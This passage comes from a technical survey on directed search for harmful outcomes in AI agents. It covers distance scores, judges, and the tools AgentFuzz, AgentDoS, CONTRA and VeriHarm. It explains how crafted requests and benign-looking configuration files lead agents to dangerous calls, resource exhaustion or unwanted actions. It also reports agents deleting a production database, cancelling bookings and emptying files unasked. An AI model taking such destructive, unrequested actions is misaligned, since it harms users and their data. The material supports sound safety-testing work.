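The condition is met if no listed route works, or if something that nobody can recall or compensate for has left the environment. The tester also needs to choose a time limit, because a deleted volume that can be restored for 48 hours is recoverable at the end of a ten-minute run but lost if nobody notices for two days. The tester can advance the environment's clock before step 3 to cover late discovery.

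### When stopping is the failure

Most definitions of giving up leave out one necessary part. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define premature termination as stopping before the task is fully completed. In a fault search, that definition would include an agent that stops because the fault removed the only tool that could finish the job. An abandoned task needs three things:

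- The agent ended the run itself. A run that the harness cut off does not count.
- The goal is unfinished in the environment, whatever the agent's last message says.
- The goal was still reachable from that point, with the tools, permissions and time that the agent had left.

If the goal was out of reach, stopping was correct. *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents recognise such situations, using pairs of tasks that differ in one detail that makes it wrong to go ahead. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents stopped too late. One, asked to rebook a flight, cancelled the old reservation before finding that there was no suitable replacement, then told the user that the rebooking had failed. The cancellation may well count as an irreversible action, but the task was not abandoned, because the goal was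 out of reach, and a grader could not tell these two outcomes apart from the final message alone.

Reachability is the hardest part to establish. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) builds it into the test by starting each task from two matched checkpoints. At the clean checkpoint, the record already contains the evidence for a complete answer, so the agent should stop. At the other, the record lacks something the agent can still get, so stopping is premature. The agent can make up to four decisions and three more tool calls.

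Liu used these checkpoints to test evidence-carrying termination. Under this rule, the agent may declare a task complete only if it submits a certificate linking every required part of the answer to a tool result in the log. An ordinary program checks the links and recomputes any derived values. If a check fails, the agent must continue.

The main comparison covers 22 tasks, each run three times from both checkpoints:

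| Stopping rule | Premature stops, of 66 | Needless continuations, of 66 | Supported completions, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Same critic, with one recovery attempt | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The clean checkpoints are essential to this result because a rule that never let an agent stop would also have no premature stops. The language model in the third row got its lower number partly by continuing when it should have stopped. Evidence-carrying termination also took 0.9 more turns per run than the critic with a recovery attempt.

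These premature stops are false claims of completion, which differ from giving up. Another part of the study comes closer to testing abandonment, using 288 fixed snapshots in which the right decision was always to continue. The existing critic wrongly declared the agent stuck in 36 of them, while evidence-carrying termination did so in none. When Liu removed its check for an available way forward, evidence-carrying termination also declared the agent stuck in 36. A failed completeness check shows that the task is unfinished but not whether it is hopeless, which needs a separate check. The tasks were all synthetic, and the injected faults closely matched the checks in evidence-carrying termination, which favours that rule.

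A search over new faults has no ready-made checkpoints, but the tester can check after a run whether the goal was still reachable. The tester copies the environment as the agent left it, including any fault still active, and has a scripted solution or a second agent try to finish the task within the remaining budget. If the attempt succeeds, the goal was reachable and the first agent abandoned it. If it fails, the second agent may have been too weak, so the run belongs in a separate "undecided" group unless a hard constraint, such as a permanently missing permission, shows that nobody could have finished.

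The copy has to come from the end of the run. Solving the task from the beginning under the same fault shows only that it was solvable then, and the agent's own steps may have made it unsolvable since. The check also has to account for whether the agent had time to wait. If a tool is down for ten minutes, an agent that could have waited has abandoned the task, but one with only a minute left has not.

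### From yes or no to a gap

These checks identify inputs that meet the condition, but a search also has to rank the other inputs by how close they came. This is straightforward when the condition compares numbers. Branch distance, a standard measure in software testing, is the amount by which a comparison fails. MC2 used the same kind of information to find the exact image width that triggered a LibPNG bug.

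Suppose the target condition is that an agent pays out more than $1,000 in refunds. A run that paid out $850 has a gap of 1,000 − 850 = 150, and one that paid out $400 has a gap of 600, so the first came closer. A run that paid out exactly $1,000 would have a gap of zero without meeting the condition, so for "more than" conditions the tester adds the smallest possible step to the gap, here one cent. The examples below leave out this extra step.

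Robustness, a measure for temporal-logic conditions, extends this to values that change during a run. It gives each condition a signed margin, which is positive if the condition holds and negative if it fails. The refund run at $850 has a margin of −150. The rules for longer conditions are short:

- "Eventually A" takes the best margin at any time in the run.
- "Always A" takes the worst.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins.
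- "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

The distance is zero if the final margin is positive, and otherwise the size of the shortfall. Suppose total refunds rise from $0 to $400 and then $850, then fall to $600 when the agent reverses one. If the target is that refunds exceed $1,000 at any point in the run, the distance is $150. If they have to exceed $1,000 at the end of the run, it is $400. The choice of target depends on whether the harm occurs as soon as the money is paid out or only if it isn't recovered.

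### Combining gaps in different units

For conditions joined by "and", branch distance adds the gaps, while robustness uses only the largest one. Suppose two conditions have gaps of 0.5 and 0.4, and a new run reduces the second to 0.1. Branch distance falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which shows progress to the search, but the robustness-based distance stays at 0.5. For "or", both measures use the smaller gap, since meeting either condition is enough.

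Adding gaps causes trouble when the units differ. Suppose the target is more than $1,000 in refunds to at least five customers:

| Run | Gap in dollars | Gap in customers | Plain sum | Sum after dividing by the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $850 to five customers | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0.15 |
| $990 to one customer | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0.81 |

The plain sum ranks the second run higher, even though it is missing four of the five customers. The dollar gap dominates because its numbers are larger, and it would dominate even more in cents. Taking the larger gap instead of the sum has the same problem. Dividing each gap by its target reverses the ranking, but it also treats one missing customer as equal to $200, a judgement the tester should make deliberately.

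Other scales have drawbacks. The common formula d/(d + 1), where d is the gap, keeps every score below 1, but it turns gaps of 150 and 600 into 0.993 and 0.998, which are almost the same. Rescaling between the nearest and farthest runs so far, as AFLGo does, lets one outlier change every score. UAFuzz needs no scale when it selects seeds, because it compares one count at a time and looks at the next only to break a tie. This works if the tester can say which condition matters most.

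A surplus on one condition must not offset a shortfall on another. If an agent refunds $1,900 to a single customer, the scaled refund gap is −0.9 and the customer gap is 0.8. Their sum is −0.1, which looks like a hit even though the agent is four customers short. Setting every negative gap to zero before adding gives the correct 0.8.

Even a well-scaled gap measures only how far the values are from the target, so a run with a small gap may still be unable to reach it. If the refund tool rejects any request that would take the total above $900, the run at $850 can't reach the target, just as a seed in AFLGo can't if its short path to the target is impossible to follow.

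### Counting milestones

Many conditions have no numbers to compare. A volume either exists or doesn't, so its gap is 1 until the moment of deletion and then 0, which gives the search nothing to follow. The tester can list milestones on the way to the outcome and count those a run has not met. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, they could be:

1. The agent holds a token that can delete the production volume.
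2. The agent sends a delete request for that volume.
3. The volume is gone.
4. The customer has no way to restore it.

A run that ends after the agent finds the token has three unmet milestones, and a run that deletes a volume but can still undo the deletion has one. If the order matters, the count of met milestones should stop at the first unmet one, as UAFuzz's ordered counts do, with an unordered count to break ties.

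The number of unfinished steps is a poor milestone for an abandoned task because it measures distance from completion. An agent that has done two of ten steps and is still working may be no closer to giving up than one that has done nine. The three parts of the definition are better milestones because the missing part suggests what to change. If the agent stopped but the goal was out of reach, the fault was too severe, and the search could shorten the outage or leave another tool working. If the agent recovered and finished, the search could move the fault to a later step or make recovery take more work. This design is reasonable, but it has not yet been shown to find abandoned tasks faster.

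A milestone count fails when the agent reaches the outcome by a route that the tester did not list. Suppose a tester who knew only Railway's dashboard had listed four milestones: opening the volume's page, choosing to delete it, confirming, and letting the 48-hour window pass. The PocketOS agent met none of them, so its run would have stayed at the greatest possible distance until the API call that deleted the database. A search that used this count would have given such runs little energy and might have stopped them early.

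The list based on tokens and volumes would have covered this case because it describes the state of the environment instead of the buttons on a page. But it would miss an agent that leaves the volume in place and overwrites its records. The oracle therefore has to check every finished run independently of the milestones, and a hit gets distance zero even if some milestones are unmet. The tester can then add the new route as a second list and use the smaller of the two counts, following the rule for "or". The search also needs to reserve some runs for seeds with poor counts, since unlisted routes will often start from them.

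## Choosing a score: existing tools that direct tests of agents

Milestone counts work only if the tester can list the milestones. Four recent tools rank agent runs by other scores and steer the search toward a chosen target. They change the user's request, the agent's configuration or the wording of the task rather than injecting faults, but they still need a way to tell which of many failed runs came closest to the target.

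### Dangerous calls behind a language model

Of these tools, AgentFuzz, from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is the most similar to an ordinary directed fuzzer. Its targets are calls to dangerous functions in an agent's harness, such as a function that executes any text it receives as code. AgentFuzz searches for a user request that reaches one of these calls. If part of the request can reach the call unchecked, an outsider may be able to take over the machine.

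Graph distance fails here because of indirect calls. In Liu and colleagues' example, an agent has a web search, a document search, and a second document search that also checks permissions. Only the last contains the dangerous call. The harness sends the request to the language model, the model replies with the name of a tool, and the harness runs that tool from a single line of code that could call any of the three. Static analysis can trace back from the dangerous call to the tool that contains it, but no further, because the choice of tool exists only in the model's reply.

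Adding every possible call to the graph, as Hawkeye does, would not solve the problem. All three tools would then be equally far from that line. A request that leads to the ordinary document search may need only a few more words about permissions to become a hit, while one that leads to the web search needs a different purpose altogether. AgentFuzz therefore adds a judgement about meaning to the distance:

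F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

- **S, the semantic match,** runs from 0 to 10. A language model compares the names of the methods that ran with the names on the route to the target.
- **D, the inverse distance,** is 1/x, where x is the smallest number of steps from any executed method to the target. If the graph has no route, D is 0.
- **P, the penalty for reuse,** is 0.2 for each time the search has picked this seed, plus 0.1 for each time it has picked any seed aimed at the same route.

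Suppose the model gives the document-search seed an 8 and the web-search seed a 2, and the graph has no route from either. Their scores are then 4 and 1, so AgentFuzz mutates the document-search seed first. Each time it picks that seed, the seed's score drops by 0.3. The other seed's score drops by 0.1 because both aim at the same route. If no better seed turns up, both scores reach −0.5 after 15 picks.

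Although the weights are equal, the language model's semantic match mostly determines the ranking in practice. The match can add 5 points to a seed's score, while distance adds only 0.5 for a seed one step from the target.

AgentFuzz changes a seed in one of two ways. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request to fit the right one. If the agent chose the right tool but the run failed a condition inside it, AgentFuzz solves that condition, much as Katch does, and puts the solution into the part of the request that the agent passes to the tool. For the final check, AgentFuzz puts a harmless test value in the request, and instrumentation rather than a language model records whether that value reaches the dangerous call.

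Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source applications containing 828 dangerous calls, with five minutes for each call. It found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the applications. The group confirmed all 34 by hand, and 23 have received CVE identifiers. The runs took about two hours of computing per vulnerability. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that relies on static analysis, found 10 of the same vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

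The group also checked 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found that one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, although one case is too few for a reliable estimate. The group's reported recall of 97% counts only that one miss.

To see which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found, of 35 known |
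|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Seeds chosen without the semantic match | 27 |
| Seeds chosen at random | 26 |
| No mutation, starting requests only | 25 |
| Generic starting requests | 19 |

A language model wrote the starting requests from the names of the tools, and these found 25 vulnerabilities before any search began. Mutating seeds at random raised the total to 26, choosing them by distance raised it to 27, and including the semantic match raised it to 34. Each figure is a single count, so a difference of one could easily be luck. The gap between 27 and 34 is better evidence that the semantic match guided this search and that graph distance contributed little.

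### When reaching the call is not enough

AgentFuzz still targets a program location. AgentDoS, from *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), targets an outcome in which the agent uses up the machine's memory or disk space and stops responding. For example, an agent may download files for a user and never delete them, eventually filling the disk.

AgentDoS first works out when the agent releases the resource. Some data disappears after one reply, some stays until the chat session ends, and some is never deleted. For data that lasts one reply, the tool measures peak use during the run. For the other two kinds it measures what remains afterwards, because small amounts can build up. The score is

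S = 0.5(1/x + L) + 0.5R − N

Here x is again the graph distance, and L is a language model's rating of the request, up to 15 points. R is the measured increase in use as a percentage of the machine's total, and N is the number of times the search has picked the seed.

Suppose two new requests both lead the agent to download something onto a 10-gigabyte disk. The first gets 12 points from the language model and leaves 100 megabytes behind, or 1% of the disk. The second gets 9 points and leaves 3 gigabytes, or 30%. Without the distance term, which is the same for both, their scores are 6.5 and 19.5. Including the measured disk use correctly puts the second request far ahead, even though the language model gave it fewer points.

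AgentDoS also changes its mutations once a request reaches the target call. Before that, it rewrites the request so that the agent invokes the right tool. Afterwards, it tries to make the tool use more resources. Hawkeye makes a similar switch when a seed reaches the target function.

In tests on 20 open-source agents, AgentDoS found 36 vulnerabilities, 15 of which have CVE identifiers. Luo and colleagues also directly compared aiming at a location with aiming at an outcome by giving AgentFuzz the same target calls and final check. AgentFuzz found only 3 of the 38 known vulnerabilities. In 30 of its 35 misses, its requests reached the target call but did not make the agent use enough memory or disk. In the other five, it started a new chat session for every request, so nothing could accumulate across requests.

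AgentFuzz also lacked the mutations that increase resource use, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. Choosing AgentDoS's seeds at random tests its score more directly, and reduced the number found from 36 to 25. With no mutation, AgentDoS found 16, so it depended on the search more than AgentFuzz, whose starting requests alone found 25 of its 34.

Resource exhaustion is a convenient target because it happens gradually. A disk that is 30% full is measurably closer to full than one at 1%. A deletion happens all at once, so a search for one needs another way to measure progress.

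### A judge's estimate of closeness

The score can come from a judge, a language model that reads the run and estimates how close it came to the target. CONTRA (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) gets its score entirely from a judge. It tests OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users customise with text files describing things such as its values, its memory of past sessions and its recurring tasks. Users can also install skills, which are instructions for using an outside service. Given a skill and an unwanted action, such as raising a speaker's volume to an unsafe level, CONTRA searches for harmless-looking files that lead the assistant to take the action without being told to.

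The search starts from a fresh installation and works like this:

1. Pick a configuration from the archive, which holds every configuration tried so far with its score.
2. Have a language model propose five variants, each with a change to one file. The changes must be realistic and must not request the action or use tricks such as hidden instructions.
3. Run the assistant with each variant, using simulated tools so that nothing real can break.
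4. Have the judge read each run, decide whether the action took place, and rate the run's safety from 1 (severely unsafe) to 5 (safe).
5. Stop if the action took place and the rating is 3 or lower. Otherwise, add the variant to the archive and go back to step 1.

Since each configuration grows out of an earlier one, the archive forms a tree. The closeness score is

h = s × ln P

where s is the safety rating and P is the probability that the judge assigns to "the action took place". The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the best possible score is 0. A run with P = 0.1 and a rating of 2 scores −4.6. The same P with a rating of 5 gives −11.5, so at equal probability CONTRA prefers the less safe run.

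Nöther and colleagues added the safety rating because the judge also counted actions that the user had explicitly approved. The rating keeps such runs from ending the search, but it hardly affects their scores. If the judge assigns a probability P of 0.99 that an approved action took place and gives the run a safety rating of 5, the score is 5 × ln 0.99, or about −0.05. This is higher than the score of −2.4 for an unapproved near miss with P = 0.3 and a rating of 2. The search could keep returning to configurations in which the user approves the action. Multiplying P by a term that falls as safety rises would avoid this.

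CONTRA does not always pick the best configuration. A fifth of the probability is spread evenly over the archive, and the rest favours high scores:

p(i) = 0.2/n + 0.8 × e^(0.4hᵢ) / (sum of e^(0.4h) over the archive)

If three configurations score −2, −5 and −12, their chances of being picked are about 67%, 25% and 8%. The share of picks spread evenly across configurations keeps the search from abandoning one that the judge scored too low. For the same reason, AFLGo never entirely stops fuzzing distant seeds.

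Nöther and colleagues tested 1,590 unwanted actions across 473 popular skills, with up to 125 new configurations per search. CONTRA produced the action in 39.2% of cases and found at least one for 75.1% of the skills. A separate judge rated 91.8% of the successful configurations as harmless in themselves. The comparison with other attacks used 100 skills and 309 actions:

| Method | Share of unwanted actions produced |
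|---|---|
| Asking for the action directly | 1.3% |
| Hiding the instruction in a tool's output | 7.8% |
| CONTRA | 38.2% |

These baselines show that a harmless-looking configuration can be more dangerous than an open request, which the assistant often refuses. They do not show that the closeness score helped, because neither baseline searches through configurations. Testing that would require comparing CONTRA with a version that picks at random. If every new configuration had a 0.4% chance of producing the action, 125 tries without the score would produce it at least once 39% of the time.

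Some of the successful runs are also relevant to a search over faults. In one recurring pattern, the assistant misused a tool, for example by messaging the wrong person, and then made things worse by sending many follow-up emails. About 69% of successes involved a change to the file of recurring tasks. The assistant carries out these tasks without a user present and seldom stops to ask for confirmation.

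### Two tests in place of a judge

VeriHarm relies on executable tests instead. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find coding tasks that an agent completes correctly while causing harm that nobody asked for. In the paper's example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. The changed version adds that running the script again should not append the same content twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change.

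VeriHarm starts from an existing task that already has a test of correctness. It runs an agent on the original task, and a second language model, the proposer, reads that run. The proposer then makes a small change to the wording and writes a harm test for the side effect it expects. After the agent attempts the new version, VeriHarm runs both tests on the files and settings the agent left behind. The proposer uses the results to decide what to revise:

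| Task done | Harm done | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A hit, so the search stops |
| No | Yes | The new wording causes the harm but has strayed from the original task |
| Yes | No | The wording is too weak, or the harm test fails to detect the harm |
| No | No | Both the wording and the harm test need another look |

The proposer also receives the record of the failed run. This matters because the tests alone give the same result whether an agent almost emptied the file or never opened it.

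Chen and colleagues tried this on 200 tasks with four agents and two proposers, allowing five attempts each time. The search found a hit in 64.1% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 as the proposer and in 70.6% with GPT-5.5. Only 16.1% and 21.1% succeeded on the first attempt, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the feedback helps. But repeated attempts would find more hits even without feedback. A better sign is the success rate among the cases still unsolved at each attempt, which follows from their figures:

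| Proposer | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16% | 20% | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 28% | 24% | 21% | 15% |

These rates rise on the second attempt, and with Claude Opus 4.7 they stay above the first-attempt rate on every later attempt. Without useful feedback they should fall from the start, because the easy cases drop out first, so the feedback seems to have helped, though not by a lot. Some of the improvement may have come from harm tests becoming easier to trigger, because the proposer can rewrite the test as well as the task.

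That possibility is serious because an executable test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. The search produced 1,046 candidates, all of which had passed both tests. Chen and colleagues had language models rate how sensible each one was and kept the 150 highest-rated as a benchmark. Human reviewers then checked 25 candidates from the top 150 and 25 from the bottom 150, and accepted 84% of the first group and 8% of the second. A tester who writes the harm test before the search and keeps it fixed avoids much of this problem.

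The benchmark also elicited harm from stronger agents not used to build it. Four of them completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but they caused the specified harm while completing 58.2% of the tasks. Only 37.0% of all attempts completed the task without the harm. The tests check only the final state, so they miss an agent that loosens a file's permissions and later restores them. Searching for such temporary harm also requires an event log.

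### What each kind of feedback can reveal

The four tools differ both in what guides the search and in what confirms a hit:

| Tool | Target | What it changes | What guides the search | What confirms a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | Dangerous call | User's request | Judged meaning, with a little graph distance | Test value arrives at the call |
| AgentDoS | Exhausted memory or disk | User's request | Measured use, judged meaning and distance | Agent stops responding |
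| CONTRA | Chosen unwanted action | Configuration files | Judge's probability and safety rating | The same judge |
| VeriHarm | Completed task with unintended harm | Task wording and harm test | Two test results and the failed run | The two tests |

A measurement like disk use is the most informative feedback because it shows whether a change helped and by how much, but few outcomes have such a measurement. Separate tests show which part of the target condition is missing, so they suit an abandoned task, whose definition has three parts. But they give the same result for every run that fails in the same way. A judge can rank those runs too, for instance by distinguishing an agent that considered deleting the database from one that never opened it. However, a judge can be wrong in ways that a search will exploit.

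### Runs that only sound close

Because a judge scores a run from its text, it can confuse discussion of an outcome with progress toward it. Suppose one agent writes at length about deleting an old database, asks the user and then leaves it alone, while another never mentions deletion but obtains a token that would allow it. A judge may well score the first run higher, although a milestone count would favour the second. In a fault search, a judge that relies on the trajectory may also give full credit for a deletion that a tool falsely reported.

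In AgentDoS, two thirds of the points in the language model's rating have nothing to do with closeness to the target. The model awards up to 5 points each for clarity, conciseness and relevance, so a well-written request for the wrong tool can get 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, while a clumsy request for the right one can get 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. The measured resource use makes up for this only once a request reaches the target call.

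Random error also wastes runs of the agent. In AgentFuzz, if the language model rates a seed two points too high, the seed's score rises by 1. The reuse penalty takes five picks to cancel that advantage over an equally good seed aimed at the same route, and each pick runs the agent again. Averaging several ratings from the judge would reduce random error, but not a steady preference for dramatic wording. The tester should also keep the judge and its instructions unchanged throughout a search. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that resistance to manipulation depends heavily on which model is the judge and how it is instructed.

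The judge's errors matter most when it also determines what counts as a hit. If it gives a false positive in 1% of runs, a search that makes up to 125 attempts and stops at the first positive would end in a reported hit 72% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²⁵), even if the outcome were impossible.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in tests of whether attacks can get chatbots to give harmful answers. The study compared the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels, and the judges often did little better than chance. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful benefited especially from the judge's false alarms. The human labels covered only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so the sample was harder to judge than ordinary output. But a directed search produces a similar sample, since it keeps the runs its judge scores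 highly.

CONTRA's judge did much better when Nöther and colleagues checked it against human labels. It was right in 98.5% of 200 runs, half of which it had counted as successes. At most three of those 100 successes were false, so most of the reported hits are probably real, at least within the simulation. Together, the two results suggest that a judge's accuracy has to be measured on runs from the search in which it will be used. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe AutoElicit, another search for harmless instructions that lead to harm. They used automated evaluators to guide the search, then published 117 instructions that people had verified.

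AgentFuzz's approach is the safest for a fault search: a judge helps choose the next seed, and a program confirms the hit. A bad ranking then wastes runs but cannot produce a false discovery. The tester can also check the ranking by taking some high-scoring and some low-scoring runs and continuing each several times from a fixed intermediate state. If the high-scoring runs do not reach the outcome more often, the judge's scores are measuring something other than closeness. The share of continuations that reach the outcome estimates the prefix value, which could also serve as the score.

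## Measuring distance as the chance of reaching the outcome

If a tester knew exactly how often each intermediate state leads to the outcome, the search would need no other score. This probability is the state's prefix value. For a history h, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far, V(h) is the probability that the run ends in the target outcome if the agent continues from there. The ideal distance is

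D(h) = −ln V(h)

A state from which the outcome is certain has distance 0. A chance of 50% gives a distance of 0.7, 10% gives 2.3 and 1% gives 4.6. If the outcome has become impossible, the distance is infinite.

Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of states and turns multiplied probabilities into distances that add up. Suppose an agent finds a deletion token in 10% of runs, and 20% of the runs that find it go on to delete the database. If there is no other way to delete the database, the chance of deletion at the start is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, a distance of 3.9. Once the agent has the token, the distance is 1.6, so finding it covered 2.3 of the 3.9. Counting milestones would instead give both steps the same length.

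The prefix value depends on the agent, the number of steps it has left and the faults still active. Before the first step, it equals the fault's hit rate, so the same measure can rank whole faults and partial runs. At the end of a run, it is 1 if the run reached the outcome and 0 if it missed, so every miss is infinitely far away. To rank finished misses, a search has to use the highest value each run reached. The point where a run reached its highest value is also the best place to restart it.

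Chemists call the same quantity the committor and use it when they simulate how molecules change from one state to another. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) describes it as the optimal guide for splitting, a method that estimates the probabilities of rare events by copying the most promising runs.

### The score already contains the answer

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can directly compute this score for a language model. The value of a piece of text is the average of the values of all its one-token extensions, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The value of each extension depends on its own extensions in the same way, and so on to the end of the text. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has 50,257 tokens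 to choose from, so even ten tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ continuations.

The argument is also circular. Before the model has written anything, the ideal score is the probability of the rare outcome, so anyone who could compute the score would already have solved the problem it was meant to help with. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) similarly notes that, for molecules, the committor gives the most precise estimates splitting can achieve, but finding it is typically much harder than estimating the rare probability.

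Training a model to predict the score has the same difficulty, because training requires examples of the outcome. If a deletion happens once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs will produce about ten examples.

Still, a search can work with an imperfect score as long as it puts states in roughly the right order, and the chance of reaching the outcome is easier to measure from states further along. Suppose the chance of a deletion is 0.1% at the start and 20% once the agent has the token. Twenty runs from the start will almost certainly produce no deletion, while 20 runs from the second state will produce about four. Pigeon and colleagues use this in a loop for molecules. A rough committor guides the splitting, which produces more of the rare transitions, and those are used to improve the committor. The same loop is a reasonable design for agents.

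### Restarting from saved states

The most direct estimate comes from restarting a run at an intermediate state many times and counting the outcomes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents, with success at the task as the outcome. They ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then selected failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts, since a task it always or never solves has little to reveal about where a run went wrong. Their procedure was:

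1. Rebuild the environment by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container. If an output or a changed file differs from the record, discard the run.
2. Give the agent the recorded messages up to the chosen step and let it continue with the steps it has left.
3. Run the task's own tests on the result.
4. Do this eight times at checkpoints five to ten steps apart, then add more restarts where the success rate falls sharply.

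This gave value curves for 47 failed runs, and a second agent built on a smaller model supplied another 60. In one of the 47, the agent was trying to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 restarts after step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless file search because it had come to suspect the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 restarts after that step succeeded.

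The largest drop tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run and usually before the agent had edited any file. But only 17 of the 47 runs lost at least half their value in a single drop. The other 30 lost value more gradually, so a search for one decisive step will often find nothing clear.

Shen and colleagues also define a point of no return as the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. At a given point, 24 restarts with no successes meet this standard, but 24 with one success do not. A run past the point of no return may still have a small chance of success, which matters when searching for an outcome that happens 5% of the time.

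For an unwanted outcome, the tester would replace the task's tests with the oracle for the target condition. A value near 0 would then mean that the run can probably no longer reach the outcome, and a value near 1 would mean that the agent is almost certain to cause it. The value could be near 1 many steps before the outcome occurs.

Four language-model judges also read the 47 failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. For 66% of their labels, the measured chance of success did not drop at the marked step. In the Matplotlib run, three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked a passing test at step 49. The 66% probably includes some small drops that the measurements missed, because many comparisons used only 16 restarts on each side, too few to detect a fall from 30% to 20% about a third of the time. The judges were also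 looking for mistakes rather than estimating probabilities. Even so, a search should not assume that the step a judge marks is the one that changed the outcome.

### What 20 restarts can show

If a state's true value is V, the standard error of an estimate from n restarts is

√(V(1 − V)/n)

With V = 0.1 and n = 20, this is √(0.09/20), or about 0.07, which is two-thirds of V. The tester expects two hits but will see none 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), which would make the distance infinite. Adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the counts avoids this. No hits in 20 then gives an estimate of 1/22 and a distance of 3.1, and two hits give 3/22 and a distance of 2.0.

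Comparing states is just as uncertain. If one state leads to the outcome 10% of the time and another 20%, the worse state will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time when each gets 20 restarts. Telling them apart reliably takes about 200 restarts from each. A search that picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick states whose estimates are high by chance, so it should measure those states again with fresh restarts.

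Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run, 55 of them only to test the judges. If a restart costs half as much as a full run, 331 restarts would cost roughly $120 to $590 at the SWE-bench prices given earlier. That is too expensive to do for every run, but a search can include a few restarts from the states that a cheaper score ranks highest. These restarts are also part of the search, since any of them may produce a hit.

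Restarting requires an exact copy of the state, and repeating the recorded commands often fails to produce one. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried with the larger model, because some commands printed random values. Saving the environment during the run avoids this. In a fault search, the saved copy must include the fault's current state, such as the minutes left in an outage, and any simulated outside services.

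The number of remaining steps also affects the estimate. With the larger model, 31% of restarts ended because the agent ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a full new step allowance at each checkpoint of ten runs, the largest drop in value stayed within three steps of its old position in only six of them. A late drop may therefore mean that few steps remained rather than that the agent made a mistake.

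### Pooling runs that pass through the same state

Grouping similar states from different runs takes less computation, because each new run improves the estimates for every group it passes through. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict safety violations. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often runs move from one combination of facts to another, which gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. From this chain it calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

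This is one of the few methods that predict a specified outcome instead of task failure. In tests with simulated household agents, warning the agent when the predicted risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed about 80% as many tasks as before. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test whether the predictions could also guide a search toward unsafe behaviour.

For an agent search, the facts could be the milestones from the deletion example. The chain would then use ordinary runs to estimate the length of each step toward the outcome, as AFLGopher does for program branches. Its weakness is that it doesn't record how the agent reached its current state. It gives the same value to all runs in which the agent holds a token, even if the user in one of them has just told the agent not to touch the production database.

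Rare outcomes need special care here. To avoid treating an unseen move as impossible, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add 1 to the count of every move that the tester considers possible:

P = (times the move occurred + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible moves)

If 20 runs visited a state with five possible next moves and none led to a deletion, the formula still gives the deletion a probability of 1/25, or 4%. If the true figure is 0.1%, the estimate is 40 times too high. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used plain frequencies instead in their driving tests, because the formal guarantee for the smoothed version would have required far too much data. They learned each driving model from only 30 runs, which they acknowledge is far fewer than a guarantee requires.

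### Predictors trained on finished runs

A learned predictor can use much more information from a run than a few yes-or-no facts. The simplest way to train one is to cut finished runs into prefixes and label each prefix with the run's final outcome, so nobody has to label individual steps. If 30% of the runs that begin in a similar way fail, the predictor should learn to score that beginning at about 0.3.

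Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, argue that this makes learning hard because most steps reveal little. They had three language models read failed runs and rate each turn's relevance to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly, and the first came on average 59% to 84% of the way through the run. Like the judges' labels in Shen and colleagues' study, these ratings may show when a failure became visible in the text, which can be long after the agent lost its chance of success.

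Baidya and colleagues' predictor gives each turn a risk score and a weight, and learns both by predicting the final outcome from the weighted sum of the scores. The weights depend on the whole run, so a second model learns to approximate them from the part seen so far. The final prediction combines the strongest evidence up to that point with the simple prefix predictor's score.

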